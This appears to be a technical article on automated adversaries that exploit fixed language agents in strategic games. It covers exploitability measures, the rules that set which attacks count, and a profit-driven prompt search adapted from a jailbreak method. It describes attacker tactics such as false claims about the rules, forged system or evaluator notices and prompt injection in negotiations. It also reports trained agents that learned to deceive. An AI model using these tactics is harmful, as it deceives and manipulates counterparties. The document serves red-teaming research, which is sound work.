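# Building automated adversaries against language agents in strategic games

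## What does it mean to exploit a fixed language agent?

A language agent is a language model, together with its prompt and settings, that plays a game such as poker, a sealed-bid auction or a price negotiation by sending messages and choosing actions. An automated adversary is an opponent that a program builds to beat one particular agent. The program may search over prompts and messages, train a second model by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), or have a language model write the strategy. The agent under test is the target, and the opponent built against it is the attacker. The main question is how much the attacker can earn.

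Results against ordinary opponents are a poor guide to that amount. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) built a program called Solly for a reduced form of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits in the players' hands. (Solly is a small neural network, not a language model, but the same point applies to language agents.) Solly won 48 percent of 100 two-player hands against veterans of the Wall Street game, which is about even, and 55 percent of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers then trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of Solly. Solly won 44 percent of 1,000 hands against this opponent and lost about $12 per 100 hands, with a standard error of $3.

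### Games and policies

The rules of a two-player game specify what each player can do and when, what each player sees, and what each player earns at the end. One complete play of the game is an episode. In a zero-sum game, such as poker or rock-paper-scissors, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. In a general-sum game, they need not. One example is the buyer-seller game that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use as a test in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. The seller has a private production cost and the buyer has a private budget. If they agree on a price, the seller earns the price minus the cost and the buyer earns the budget minus the price. If they don't agree, both earn nothing. The seller wants a higher price than the buyer does, but any price between the cost and the budget leaves both better off than no deal.

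A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each message or action in every situation a player can be in. A situation here means what the player knows, which is usually only part of the full state of the game. For example, a poker player's policy can depend on her own cards and the betting so far, but not on her opponents' hidden cards. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to conversation in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*. At any point, a speaker knows the dialogue so far, their own earlier actions, and any private information, such as the days they are free to meet.

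A language model fits this definition. Given a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying those probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. If the text contains the rules, the private information and the conversation so far, the model therefore gives a probability for every message and move the agent might produce.

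The policy that an adversary exploits, however, depends on both the model and the prompt, and small changes to the prompt can matter a great deal. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six current models play matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Foster varied the letters that named the actions and the order in which the prompt listed them. In the version where neither action has any advantage, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, reasoned before answering and picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. Reversing the list made it choose the other action. So it makes little sense to ask how exploitable Gemma 4 is without specifying the prompt and settings.

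### Why freezing the target helps

Suppose nobody retrains the target or edits its prompt during the search for attackers. The target can still react to what it hears within an episode, because its policy includes those reactions. But it does not learn during the test. In Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, by contrast, the opponents update their parameters between episodes while another agent tries to steer what they learn.

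When both players adapt, no policy is best in itself, because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Fixing the target's policy removes this circularity. To the attacker, the target's replies become random events with fixed odds, like the shuffle of a deck. The attacker sends a message, the target's policy sets the probability of each reply, and the attacker sees the reply and chooses again, until the game ends and the rules determine the payoff. The attacker doesn't see the target's private information, but it can average over what that information might be. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) likewise explain that fixing one agent's policy leaves a single-agent environment.

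Each attacker policy *a* has an expected payoff U(*a*, target) against the fixed target. A best response is a policy that maximizes this payoff, so finding one is an optimization problem. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi et al., 2026) formulates its attack on bargaining and bidding agents this way, with the attacker's profit as the payoff.

The attacker does not need to randomize, because a fixed agent does not adapt to exploit a predictable opponent. A randomized policy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the deterministic policies it mixes, so at least one of them does at least as well.

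Let V\*(target) be the highest expected payoff that any attacker can get. Then for every attacker *a*,

U(*a*, target) ≤ max over all *a′* of U(*a′*, target) = V\*(target).

Any single attacker's true expected payoff is therefore a lower bound on V\*, however the attacker was found. Dewey and colleagues describe their trained opponent's score as a lower bound, since a better exploiter of Solly may exist. This bound applies to the true expectation, which an average over a few dozen episodes can exceed by luck. Because it is only a lower bound, a poor attacker's low score is compatible with a V\* anywhere up to the payoff ceiling, the most that the rules let an attacker earn whatever the target does.

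### Exploitability in zero-sum games

V\* is not yet a measure of weakness, because some seats at some tables are profitable even against perfect play. Something has to come off. In a zero-sum game the right amount comes from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and which Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, state in a convenient form: the highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does, equals the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold that player. This common number is the value of the game. With *v* as the value to the attacker's seat,

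exploitability = V\*(target) − *v*.

Exploitability is never negative, since the attacker can guarantee at least *v* against any policy. It is zero exactly when no attacker can get more than *v* against the target's policy. *Measured* exploitability is the same quantity calculated with the best attacker found instead of a true best response.

Many games treat the two seats differently, so researchers usually average over both. The value to one seat is minus the value to the other, so the two values cancel, and the average of the two best-response payoffs is the exploitability. This means researchers don't need to know *v*. In small games, they can compute exploitability exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this by linear programming, because brittle agents can score well against fixed baseline opponents by profiting from those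 opponents' quirks while remaining open to attack themselves.

A strong opponent can win far less from an agent than a best response would. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement learning method to play Leduc poker, a small version of poker. An opponent close to equilibrium play won 0.72 units a game from it. An exact best response would have won about 2.39, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than the 2.37 it would win from an agent choosing its moves at random. The near-equilibrium opponent therefore won less than a third of the possible amount, because its policy aims to be hard to beat rather than to win as much as possible from one particular agent.

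### Why bargaining has no single reference value

A general-sum game has no single baseline to subtract from the attacker's payoff. Each player still has a security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself, but its payoff in an equilibrium (a pair of policies in which neither player gains by changing alone) can be higher, and can differ between equilibria. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a game with five actions per player and exactly two equilibria. The first player gets 4 in one and 3 in the other, and its security level is 2. An attacker in that seat who gets 3.5 has exploited the target by 1.5, 0.5 or minus 0.5, depending on whether the baseline is the security level, the lower equilibrium payoff or the higher one, and the rules of the game don't determine which to use.

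In a general-sum game, the attacker can gain without the target losing. For example, an opponent might spot a mutually useful trade that the target would have missed. The opponent earns more, but the target is better off too, so it would be odd to call this exploitation.

Researchers therefore use two substitutes. One is the attacker's gain over an unoptimized opponent, where *a*₀ is the opponent before any search or training:

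gain = U(*a*, target) − U(*a*₀, target).

The other is the target's loss below what it could have guaranteed itself:

loss = target's guarantee − target's expected payoff against *a*.

In a negotiation, the target can guarantee itself at least the payoff from walking away, because it can always refuse a deal. Negotiation researchers call this payoff the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement; *PieArena* (2026) defines it as the most valuable of a party's outside options. In a zero-sum game, the loss formula reduces to exploitability. The target can guarantee itself −*v* and gets −V\* against a best response, so its loss is V\* − *v*.

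Wang and colleagues report figures of both kinds for a bargaining game. Two players divide 100 units, each with a private cost of 30. An accepted division therefore leaves 40 for the two to share after costs, and a breakdown leaves each with 0. The attacker's ceiling is 70. Three of the six targets show how the measures behave:

| Target | Attacker before optimization | Attacker after | Gain | Target's payoff after |
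|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | 44.5 | −25.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | 21.15 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | 18.85 | −13.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B does badly on either measure. It lost 25 units when it could have lost nothing by refusing. The two measures rank GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2 in opposite orders. GPT-5.2 is the hardest of all six targets by the attacker's gain, but it did much worse than Kimi-K2 by its own loss. The difference may come from how often GPT-5.2 refused. Payoffs add up to 40 after a deal and to 0 after a breakdown, and GPT-5.2's row adds up to 26, which is what 13 deals in 20 episodes would produce. If that is what happened, GPT-5.2 refused about a third of the time, which held the attacker's average down, and lost about 20 units on each deal it accepted.

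The gain depends on *a*₀, so a weaker starting opponent makes any target look more exploitable. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, avoid this by subtracting a stipulated "fair" payoff, such as an even split. They then average over a fixed pool of hostile strategies and acknowledge that the result estimates the advantage of that pool, not worst-case exploitability. The average payoff over a pool is at most that of its best strategy, which is at most V\*.

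The loss cannot reveal exploitation when the guaranteed payoff is already about as low as a player could reasonably get. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, a bidder can guarantee itself only zero. A target that lets a rival take the item for next to nothing also ends with zero, so its loss is zero. Wang and colleagues use the attacker's earnings instead in this case. If the item is worth 30 to both bidders, an attacker that earns more than 25 has won while paying less than 5. For general-sum games, it seems best to report both figures and state what *a*₀ was.

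### Rock-paper-scissors, silent and with talk

A very small example shows where the trouble lies. Let a win pay 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The target plays rock 50 percent of the time, paper 25 percent and scissors 25 percent, and says nothing. An attacker's options are worth, per round:

- paper: 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
- rock: 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- scissors: 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

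The value of the game is 0, so the target's exploitability is 0.25. An attacker that never tries paper does best by playing rock, which earns 0 on average, so the measured exploitability is zero, the same as for a flawless target.

An attacker that plays all three moves equally often also measures zero against any target. This is a real risk when the attacker is itself a language model. *Position* (2024) describes an experiment in which open models faced a player that chose rock 100 times in a row. The models kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often. As attackers, they would have scored about zero against a target whose exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

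In a game with three moves and no talk, an attacker can find the best counter by trying every move. If it can read the target's probabilities, it doesn't need to try them all. The adversary in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) looks up how likely the model is to play each move next and counters the most likely one. In some rounds, models with alignment training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, were more predictable than the raw models were in any round. Foster used only sampled replies. For each prompt in matching pennies, Foster chose the opponent's best action from half of a model's replies and scored that action on the other half. Even when the models had a random-number tool available, the opponent earned an estimated 4 to 14 percent above its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. It made no clear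 gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

Now suppose the attacker can speak before each round. The target plays as before, except that it always plays rock after one particular sentence. An attacker that says this sentence and then plays paper wins every time, so V\* rises from 0.25 to 1. But an attacker that stays silent and tests each of the three moves a million times will still estimate V\* at 0.25, with great confidence. Trying random sentences hardly helps either, because every other sentence leaves the payoffs unchanged and so gives no hint of where to search.

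Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262,144 (2^18) tokens, so there are 2^540 possible strings of thirty tokens, or more than 10^162. That exceeds the number of decision points in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, around 10^160, and Timbers and colleagues call an exact best response intractable in that game.

Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for their negotiation games. For any policy a negotiator adopts, there is an opponent against which it earns at most the best-response payoff divided by N, the number of available messages. Because the policy's probabilities over the N messages sum to 1, it sends at least one message with probability 1/N or less. The proof uses an opponent that accepts only after that message. No attacker prepared in advance can therefore do well against every target, so a tester has to search against the target at hand.

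Probably few real agents have passwords, and a search can learn from a target that responds alike to similar sentences. But milder versions of the same weakness occur without anyone planting them. When Gemma 4's replies in the even version of matching pennies are pooled over both listing orders, it appears to play each action exactly half the time, which is perfect play. An opponent who knows only the pooled figure can expect 1.5 times the base prize, while one who knows the listing order gets 2 times the base prize in every round. In the bargaining and auction games of Wang and colleagues, the messages that succeeded often made false claims about the rules, the scoring or some technical limit, and the attacker found such tactics without instructions to use them.

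Restricting the attacker to a short menu of options makes the problem solvable again. Gemp and colleagues let players choose among a few instructions to a language model, such as which style of argument to use in a debate scored 0 or 1, and computed an equilibrium over those choices. Players could then gain only 0.024 on average by switching to another option on the menu. A best response drawn from all possible messages would earn at least as much as one drawn from the menu, but the calculation doesn't show how much more it might earn.

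## Which attacks count as moves in the game?

In the rock-paper-scissors example, V\* rose from 0.25 to 1 once the attacker could speak, although the target stayed the same. An exploitability figure therefore means little without the message contract, which is the stated rules on what an attacker may say, do and know. If A(C) is the set of attacker policies that contract C permits, then

V\*(target, C) = max over all *a* in A(C) of U(*a*, target).

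Suppose contract D permits everything that C does, and more. The best attacker under C is still legal under D, so V\*(target, D) is at least V\*(target, C). Widening the contract can raise the true figure or leave it alone, but can't lower it. (In a zero-sum game, adding talk doesn't change the value *v*, because either player can ignore the messages. So exploitability follows the same rule.)

Giving the attacker more bet sizes can greatly increase the measured losses. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested a poker program that had learned the game with only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. The program lost 90 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand to a best response limited to the same four options. It lost about 2,403 thousandths per hand to a fairly simple attacker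 with 56 bet sizes, more than three times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand.

Allowing an attack more actions can lower its measured score. The same attack program won 1,048 from an older competition bot when limited to fold and call, but only 619 when it could also use all 56 bet sizes. The program looks just one action ahead, so it placed large bets too early. The bot had not changed, so the lower score shows a weakness in the program's search. A tester can avoid this by including the best attack from each narrow contract among the candidates for the wider ones.

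### From honest offers to fake officials

The narrowest useful contract for a negotiation permits only true statements. An attacker can still open with an extreme price, concede slowly and threaten to leave if it would really do so. These tactics may be enough to do well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agreements between language agents depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued.

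The next step is to permit bluffs about the attacker's own costs, limits and alternatives. In an example from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a buyer with a budget of $56 claims it can go no higher than $30, and gets the item for $30. The seller can't check such a claim, but it knows buyers have a reason to make it. Most people would call this ordinary bargaining.

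False claims about the rules are different, because the target has the rules in its prompt and can believe the claims only by trusting its opponent over its own instructions. Such claims often worked in the games of Wang and colleagues. In bargaining, some attackers claimed that the scoring was reversed, so that a tiny share was really the large one. In the auction, some claimed that the software would reject any bid above a very low limit.

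An attacker can also pose as someone else, for example by formatting a message as a notice from the system, an auditor or the evaluators that orders the target to accept. Security researchers treat this as an attack. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, defines impersonation as adding a phrase that falsely attributes a request to a trusted or authoritative figure.

Finally, an attacker can send something the game's software cannot read, such as an offer with no valid price. If the software misinterprets it, the attacker may profit without persuading the target of anything.

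### What does deception add?

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on bluffing. Five models negotiated against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and a price. If the buyer's bid was at least the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2 then scored the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral.

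The informed agents consistently misled their opponents, with average honesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, at 2.3 to 2.7. Game theory predicts that the informed side should take most of the surplus (the gap between the two limits), but it got only 28 to 42 percent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side opened with more ambitious prices and the informed side conceded towards them.

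This changed when the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as a seller and rewarded it only for its share of the surplus. With two training algorithms, average prices rose by 35 and 47 percent of the surplus, and honesty fell by 0.44 and 0.72 points. With the second algorithm, the average price ended slightly above the most the buyer should have paid.

The lies may not have produced the profit. The researchers also trained buyers, and one change to how training converted profits into rewards halved a buyer's loss of honesty, from 0.36 to 0.18 points, while its gain in payoff shrank only from 37 to 33 percent of the surplus. The judge may also have counted tough offers as dishonesty. In one negotiation over salt, the original seller and a trained one opened with similarly bland messages, but the trained seller asked for $7.00 instead of $5.50. The judge gave the original seller 2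 for honesty and the trained one 0.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not train an agent that had to tell the truth, so we can't determine from their results how much of the profit came from deception. Measuring that would require training the same attacker twice, once with false statements allowed and once with them forbidden, and comparing the payoffs.

### Two ways to draw the line

Wang and colleagues let the attacker send any text, and their search keeps whatever raises the attacker's payoff. They list 21 types of message across their four games, and about half involve posing as a system, an evaluator or some other official. They conclude that the attackers relied mainly on negotiation-style pressure, such as urgency and invented procedures, and less on the kinds of message security tests usually look for. But they don't break down the profits by message type, so it's unclear how much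 the attackers would have earned if impersonation had been against the rules.

Liu, Chen and colleagues set much tighter limits. They trained a buyer against a fixed seller, and their software intercepts any seller turn that breaks the required format or goes below the seller's cost, so no deal can lose the seller money. They did this to make the buyer learn persuasion instead of profiting from the seller's mistakes. If the buyer breaks the format or offers more than its budget, however, the episode ends with a payoff of −1.

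This rule restricts the target, not the attacker, so the buyer faces a seller plus a filter. The filter probably matters a good deal, since the same model went over its own budget in about 10 percent of test episodes when it played the buyer without training. In the bargaining game of Wang and colleagues, a similar filter would block any deal that gave the target less than its cost of 30, which would lower the most the attacker could get from 70 to 40. Five of their six optimized attackers averaged more than 40, so a filter would have hidden much of what they found.

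The case for allowing any text is that deployed agents have to read whatever their opponents write. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then played about 120,000 negotiations. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection. It placed instructions in its messages, and the opposing models obeyed them and revealed their bargaining positions. The person who wrote that agent's prompt reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to large corporations. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) lists posing as an administrator, a developer or the user among the strategies that people tried in a large public contest, so a test that forbids impersonation leaves out something that real opponents do.

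A researcher may instead want to know whether a model bargains well. An attacker that wins with a forged notice mostly shows that the target loses track of who is speaking, a serious weakness that better bargaining won't fix. The contest run by Vaccaro and colleagues didn't settle whether injection was fair play. The injecting agent was allowed to compete, but it came in the bottom 4th percentile for how satisfied its opponents were, which counted against it in the overall ranking.

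A similar question came up in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, a very strong Go program. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. When KataGo played without search (looking ahead), the attacker won 99.9 percent of games by luring it into passing too early. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo trained on, a few stray attacking stones were enough to deny it the points for a large territory. One could object that this exploited a scoring convention, not a weakness at Go, but a second test was more informative than arguing about the first. The researchers stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which used a different trick to win all 1,048 games against this version without search.

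Impersonation seems to belong in any security test, because the target itself makes the bad decision. Confusing the parser (the software that reads each move) is harder to justify as a move, because the target has done nothing wrong and will probably be deployed with different software.

Testers still need a rule for unreadable outputs, and the choice can distort the score. Wang and colleagues exclude episodes with invalid actions, although their appendix describes automatic rejection for invalid offers in the bargaining game. Exclusion lets an attacker raise its score by deliberately sending an unreadable move when it is heading for a bad result. If an attacker does this in half of its episodes and earns 60 in each of the others, it scores 60 if the tester drops the unreadable episodes, and 30 if the tester counts them as breakdowns worth 0. The score with episodes dropped can exceed V\*,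 so it is no longer a lower bound. Retries may also affect scores. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) gives models another attempt after a badly formatted output. One model needed 1.3 retries per episode, against at most 0.19 for the others, and these retries may have lowered its scores.

### A score for each contract

Since both designs answer reasonable questions, it seems best to report a score for each contract. There is a precedent in poker: *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) evaluates one agent against three versions of an attacker that differ only in which actions they may use. For negotiation, four contracts would cover most of the dispute:

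| Contract | What the attacker may do | What a jump in the score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Make offers, argue and refuse, without false statements | The target bargains poorly |
| Bluffing | Also misstate its own costs, limits and alternatives | The target trusts claims that it can't check |
| False rules | Also misstate the rules or the scoring | The target doesn't hold on to its instructions |
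| Impersonation | Also pose as the system, an evaluator or another official | The target loses track of who is speaking |

Each contract includes everything in the rows above it, so the true scores can't fall from one row to the next. The same rule for unreadable outputs should apply throughout, for example one retry and then no deal, with a count of how often each side needed it.

The narrower contracts are harder to enforce. The tester knows the attacker's real costs, so a program can check a plain numerical claim, but catching a misleading sentence requires a human or model judge. An attacker under pressure to earn more will tend to find statements that the judge misses. The any-text design of Wang and colleagues has the advantage of needing no judge. A contract that permits prices but no messages is also easy to enforce, though it tests much less.

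### What the attacker may know

The contract also has to specify what the attacker knows, both while the tester is building it and during the scored episodes. Extra information during building makes good attackers easier to find, but it doesn't change V\*, because the same policies remain legal. Extra information during the scored episodes can raise V\*, because it lets the attacker follow policies that it couldn't follow before.

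At the lowest level of access, the search receives only final payoffs, as in the study by Wang and colleagues. Full transcripts also show when the target gave way. Whether they include the target's private reasoning matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues remove each agent's reasoning before its opponent sees the turn, which is realistic because a real buyer can't read the seller's thoughts.

Access to output probabilities lets an attacker infer hidden information. Suppose a seller's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 60, and the seller refuses an offer of 50 with probability 0.2 if the cost is 20 and 0.9 if it is 60. After a refusal, the probability that the cost is 60 is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent. Lisý and Bowling's attacker updates the probabilities of all 1,326 possible pairs of private cards this way after every action. Timbers and colleagues also let their attacker use the opponent's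 policy to work out which hidden cards are likely, but not look at the actual cards. A tester who can only sample replies can estimate the output probabilities from those samples. Lisý and Bowling point out that the score is still a valid lower bound, as long as the target's actual move comes from a fresh sample.

A tester who has the model's weights can also read its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) compared levels of access in a simulated football game played by small neural networks. Attackers with access to the target's activations did as well after 5 million training steps as attackers without inside information did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. However, they also had this access during the matches, so their higher final scores depended on looser rules about access,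 and an ordinary opponent might not be able to reach them.

An attacker can benefit from practising on a copy of the target, even without access to its weights. Wang, Gleave and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but not look inside it. With a copy of a language agent, an attacker can try one message, return to the same point in the conversation and try another. Such access is realistic for open-source or commercially available agents, but less so when the prompt is secret, because a copy with a different prompt may behave differently.

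An attacker may also fail to use what it knows. Cosentino and colleagues told language agents what their opponents valued. The agents represented these values accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* uses a scripted opponent that does exploit such information, and describes that opponent as harsher than current language models. If an attacker is a language model, a low score despite generous access may mean only that the attacker didn't know how to use that access.

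## How does a search over prompts and messages find exploits?

The simplest automated attackers change only the text a language model receives, not its weights. People first wrote that text by hand. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) describes a group negotiation in which one agent was instructed to sabotage the deal by any tactic. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play either a cunning, insulting bargainer or a desperate one.

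Ranking attackers by wins instead of average payoff can favor one that earns no more money, as the cunning persona shows. Bianchi and colleagues tested it in an ultimatum game over $100, with up to eight turns of offers. The persona took more than half the money in 82 percent of the games that had a winner. But it also caused breakdowns, which paid nothing, and its average payoff was about $49, much the same as with no persona.

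Researchers still write such opponents by hand. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested their buyers against begging, insulting and unyielding sellers, and *EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) used opponents that apply pressure, play the victim or make threats. These tests are reasonable, but they cover only strategies that researchers thought of. An automated search can try many more and keep the ones that work against a particular target.

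### What the search can change

The simplest thing to optimize is a fixed message, which stays the same whatever the target replies. This suits a target that reads a text once and then acts, such as a shopping agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a seller's AI agent rewrote one product's description in each category. That product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. But the change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the category-model pairs.

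That experiment allowed one rewrite and no feedback. In *Toolflation* (2026), sellers of software tools can rewrite their tools' descriptions each round, and they see how often buyers chose each tool in the previous one. Because all the sellers can rewrite at once, a seller can't easily tell whether its own new wording or a rival's caused a change in sales. A tester can avoid this problem by freezing everything except the attacker.

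A search can instead optimize the instructions in an attacker model's prompt. The instructions describe a strategy, and the model writes its own messages in response to the target, so one set of instructions can produce many different conversations. The instructions could also tell the model to send one fixed message, so if the model obeys, the best instructions do at least as well as the best fixed message.

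Finally, a search can optimize a schedule of moods or tactics across turns. A separate rule picks the next mood or tactic, and the model writes a message that follows it. The search adjusts a few dozen numbers instead of open-ended text, but it can find only attacks that consist of the listed moods or tactics.

### Prompts as moves in a game

*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) gives a game-theoretic model that fits the second approach. A player's strategy is a prompt, and a fixed language model turns the prompt into probabilities over actions. Every prompt produces some policy, so even the best prompt earns at most V\* against a fixed target. It earns less if no prompt makes the model play a best response.

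This limit can be severe when the attacker model is weak. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language agents bargain over a price with a fixed computer program. In one condition, the prompt revealed the program's private price limit, so the agent only had to make an offer just inside it. GPT-5 captured 97 percent of the available surplus, but GPT-4o-mini captured only 18 percent. A more explicit prompt might have helped GPT-4o-mini, but a tester who used that model as the attacker could easily have concluded that the program was hard to exploit.

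The most direct way to search over prompts is to sample new instructions at random, play each one against the opponent's current mix of strategies, and keep the one with the highest payoff. Gemp and colleagues did this in a game about trading fruit. They started with instructions to be calm, assertive or submissive, plus a neutral one, and the search added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", one at a time. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls this method a "prompt-space response oracle".

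Gemp and colleagues recompute the equilibrium after adding each instruction, so the next one faces a different opponent. Against a frozen target, a tester needs only the step that searches for a better response. But random sampling doesn't use earlier results, so a prompt that nearly succeeded has no influence on the next one.

### The profit-driven search

Wang and colleagues build on their earlier successes instead. They adapted a method for finding jailbreaks, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a language model judges each attempt. They replaced the judge's score with the attacker's profit. The search goes as follows:

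1. Start with a pool of attacker prompts. The basic prompt gives the rules, the attacker's role and private value, the format for moves, and an instruction to maximize its own payoff.
2. Write several variants of each prompt, changing the conversational strategy but not the format for moves.
3. Play K episodes with each variant against the fixed target.
4. Rank the variants by their mean profit over those episodes.
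5. Keep the best variants as the new pool and return to step 2.

After the last round, the search returns the best prompt in the pool. Wang and colleagues then compare this prompt with the original attacker by playing 20 held-out episodes with each.

GPT-5.2 is the attacker model throughout. The search generates three variants of each prompt (a branching factor of 3), keeps four prompts (a width of 4) and runs for five rounds (a depth of 5). Once the pool reaches four prompts, each round tests at most 12 new ones. The total is 60 prompts if the initial pool has four, or 48 if it has one. Wang and colleagues do not report the size of the initial pool or K, the number of episodes per candidate.

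In the published pseudocode, the new pool contains only variants, not the prompts they came from. So if the best prompt of the third round has three worse variants, the search discards it permanently. A tester could fix this with little extra work by keeping a list of every prompt tested and replaying the best few at the end.

### Four games and six targets

Wang and colleagues ran the search on four games, each with up to ten turns of talk and action:

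- Ultimatum bargaining is the game described earlier, in which two players divide 100 units.
- In the first-price auction, the item is worth 30 to each bidder, and each submits one sealed bid.
- In bilateral trade, the attacker wants to rent a computer chip for a day. The rental is worth 80 to the attacker and costs the target 40 to provide.
- In the provision-point game, each player privately commits money to a shared project that needs 100 in total and is worth 70 to each of them. If the commitments fall short, both players get their money back.

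The table gives the attacker's mean payoff before and after the search. All six target models existed when the study appeared in March 2026, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current agents.

| Target | Bargaining | Auction | Trade | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.5 | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
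| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.9 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.3 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 → 42.4 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 → 39.1 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

The attacker's payoff rose in all 24 cases. In bargaining, the original attacker earned between 20 and 22, roughly an even split of the 40 units left after costs. The search raised this to more than 55 against four of the six targets.

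In the trade and project games, a successful trade leaves exactly 40 for the two players to share, and a funded project leaves at most 40. If the attacker gets more than 40, the target has therefore taken a loss that it could have avoided by refusing or committing nothing. The attacker averaged more than 40 in 12 of the 18 cases in these three games.

GPT-OSS-120B did worst. In the project game, the attacker earned exactly 70 in every test episode, so it must have paid nothing while GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 for something worth 70 to it. In the trade game, GPT-OSS-120B rented out the chip for about 20 or less on average, at most about half the chip's cost.

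The auction results show that testing against an ordinary opponent can miss a model's weaknesses. Kimi-K2 held the original attacker to average earnings of 4.5, the lowest of any target, but gave up 27.4 to the optimized attacker, the third-highest figure. Since the item was worth 30, the optimized attacker was winning it for less than 3 on average.

### What happened with GPT-5.2?

A target can lose on its deals even when the attacker's average is below 40. As explained earlier, the bargaining averages for GPT-5.2 imply 13 deals in 20 episodes, with the target losing about 20 on each deal. The attacker then gained about 60 per deal (39.1 × 20 / 13), a split of 90 to 10. These figures assume that the two players' averages come from the same episodes, but Wang and colleagues report the target's average separately, as the starting point for a test of warnings added to its prompt. For each of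 the other five targets, the two averages add up to exactly 40, so those targets accepted a deal every time.

The published confidence interval of 25.28 to 52.92 supports this reading. It extends 13.8 on either side of 39.1, and thirteen payoffs of about 60 and seven of 0 would give an interval of almost exactly that width.

The table mislabels this interval as being for the attacker's *gain*. The gain against GPT-5.2 was 18.85, which lies outside the interval. All 24 intervals in the study are instead centred on the attacker's final average, so they leave out any uncertainty about the original attacker's average. A reader who trusts the label will badly overestimate the gains. The corrected interval for the gain against GPT-5.2 is at least as wide as 5 to 33. The evidence for a gain is still good, but its size is quite uncertain.

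The missing value of K matters most for a target like GPT-5.2, because a mean over a few episodes is very noisy when payoffs jump between 0 and 60. If K were 5 and two prompts had true averages of 39 and 29, the search would rank them in the wrong order about 30 percent of the time. A handful of episodes would probably have been enough against GPT-OSS-120B, where the final attacker earned 65 in every episode. The attacker's lower score against GPT-5.2 may therefore partly reflect errors in how the search ranked prompts.

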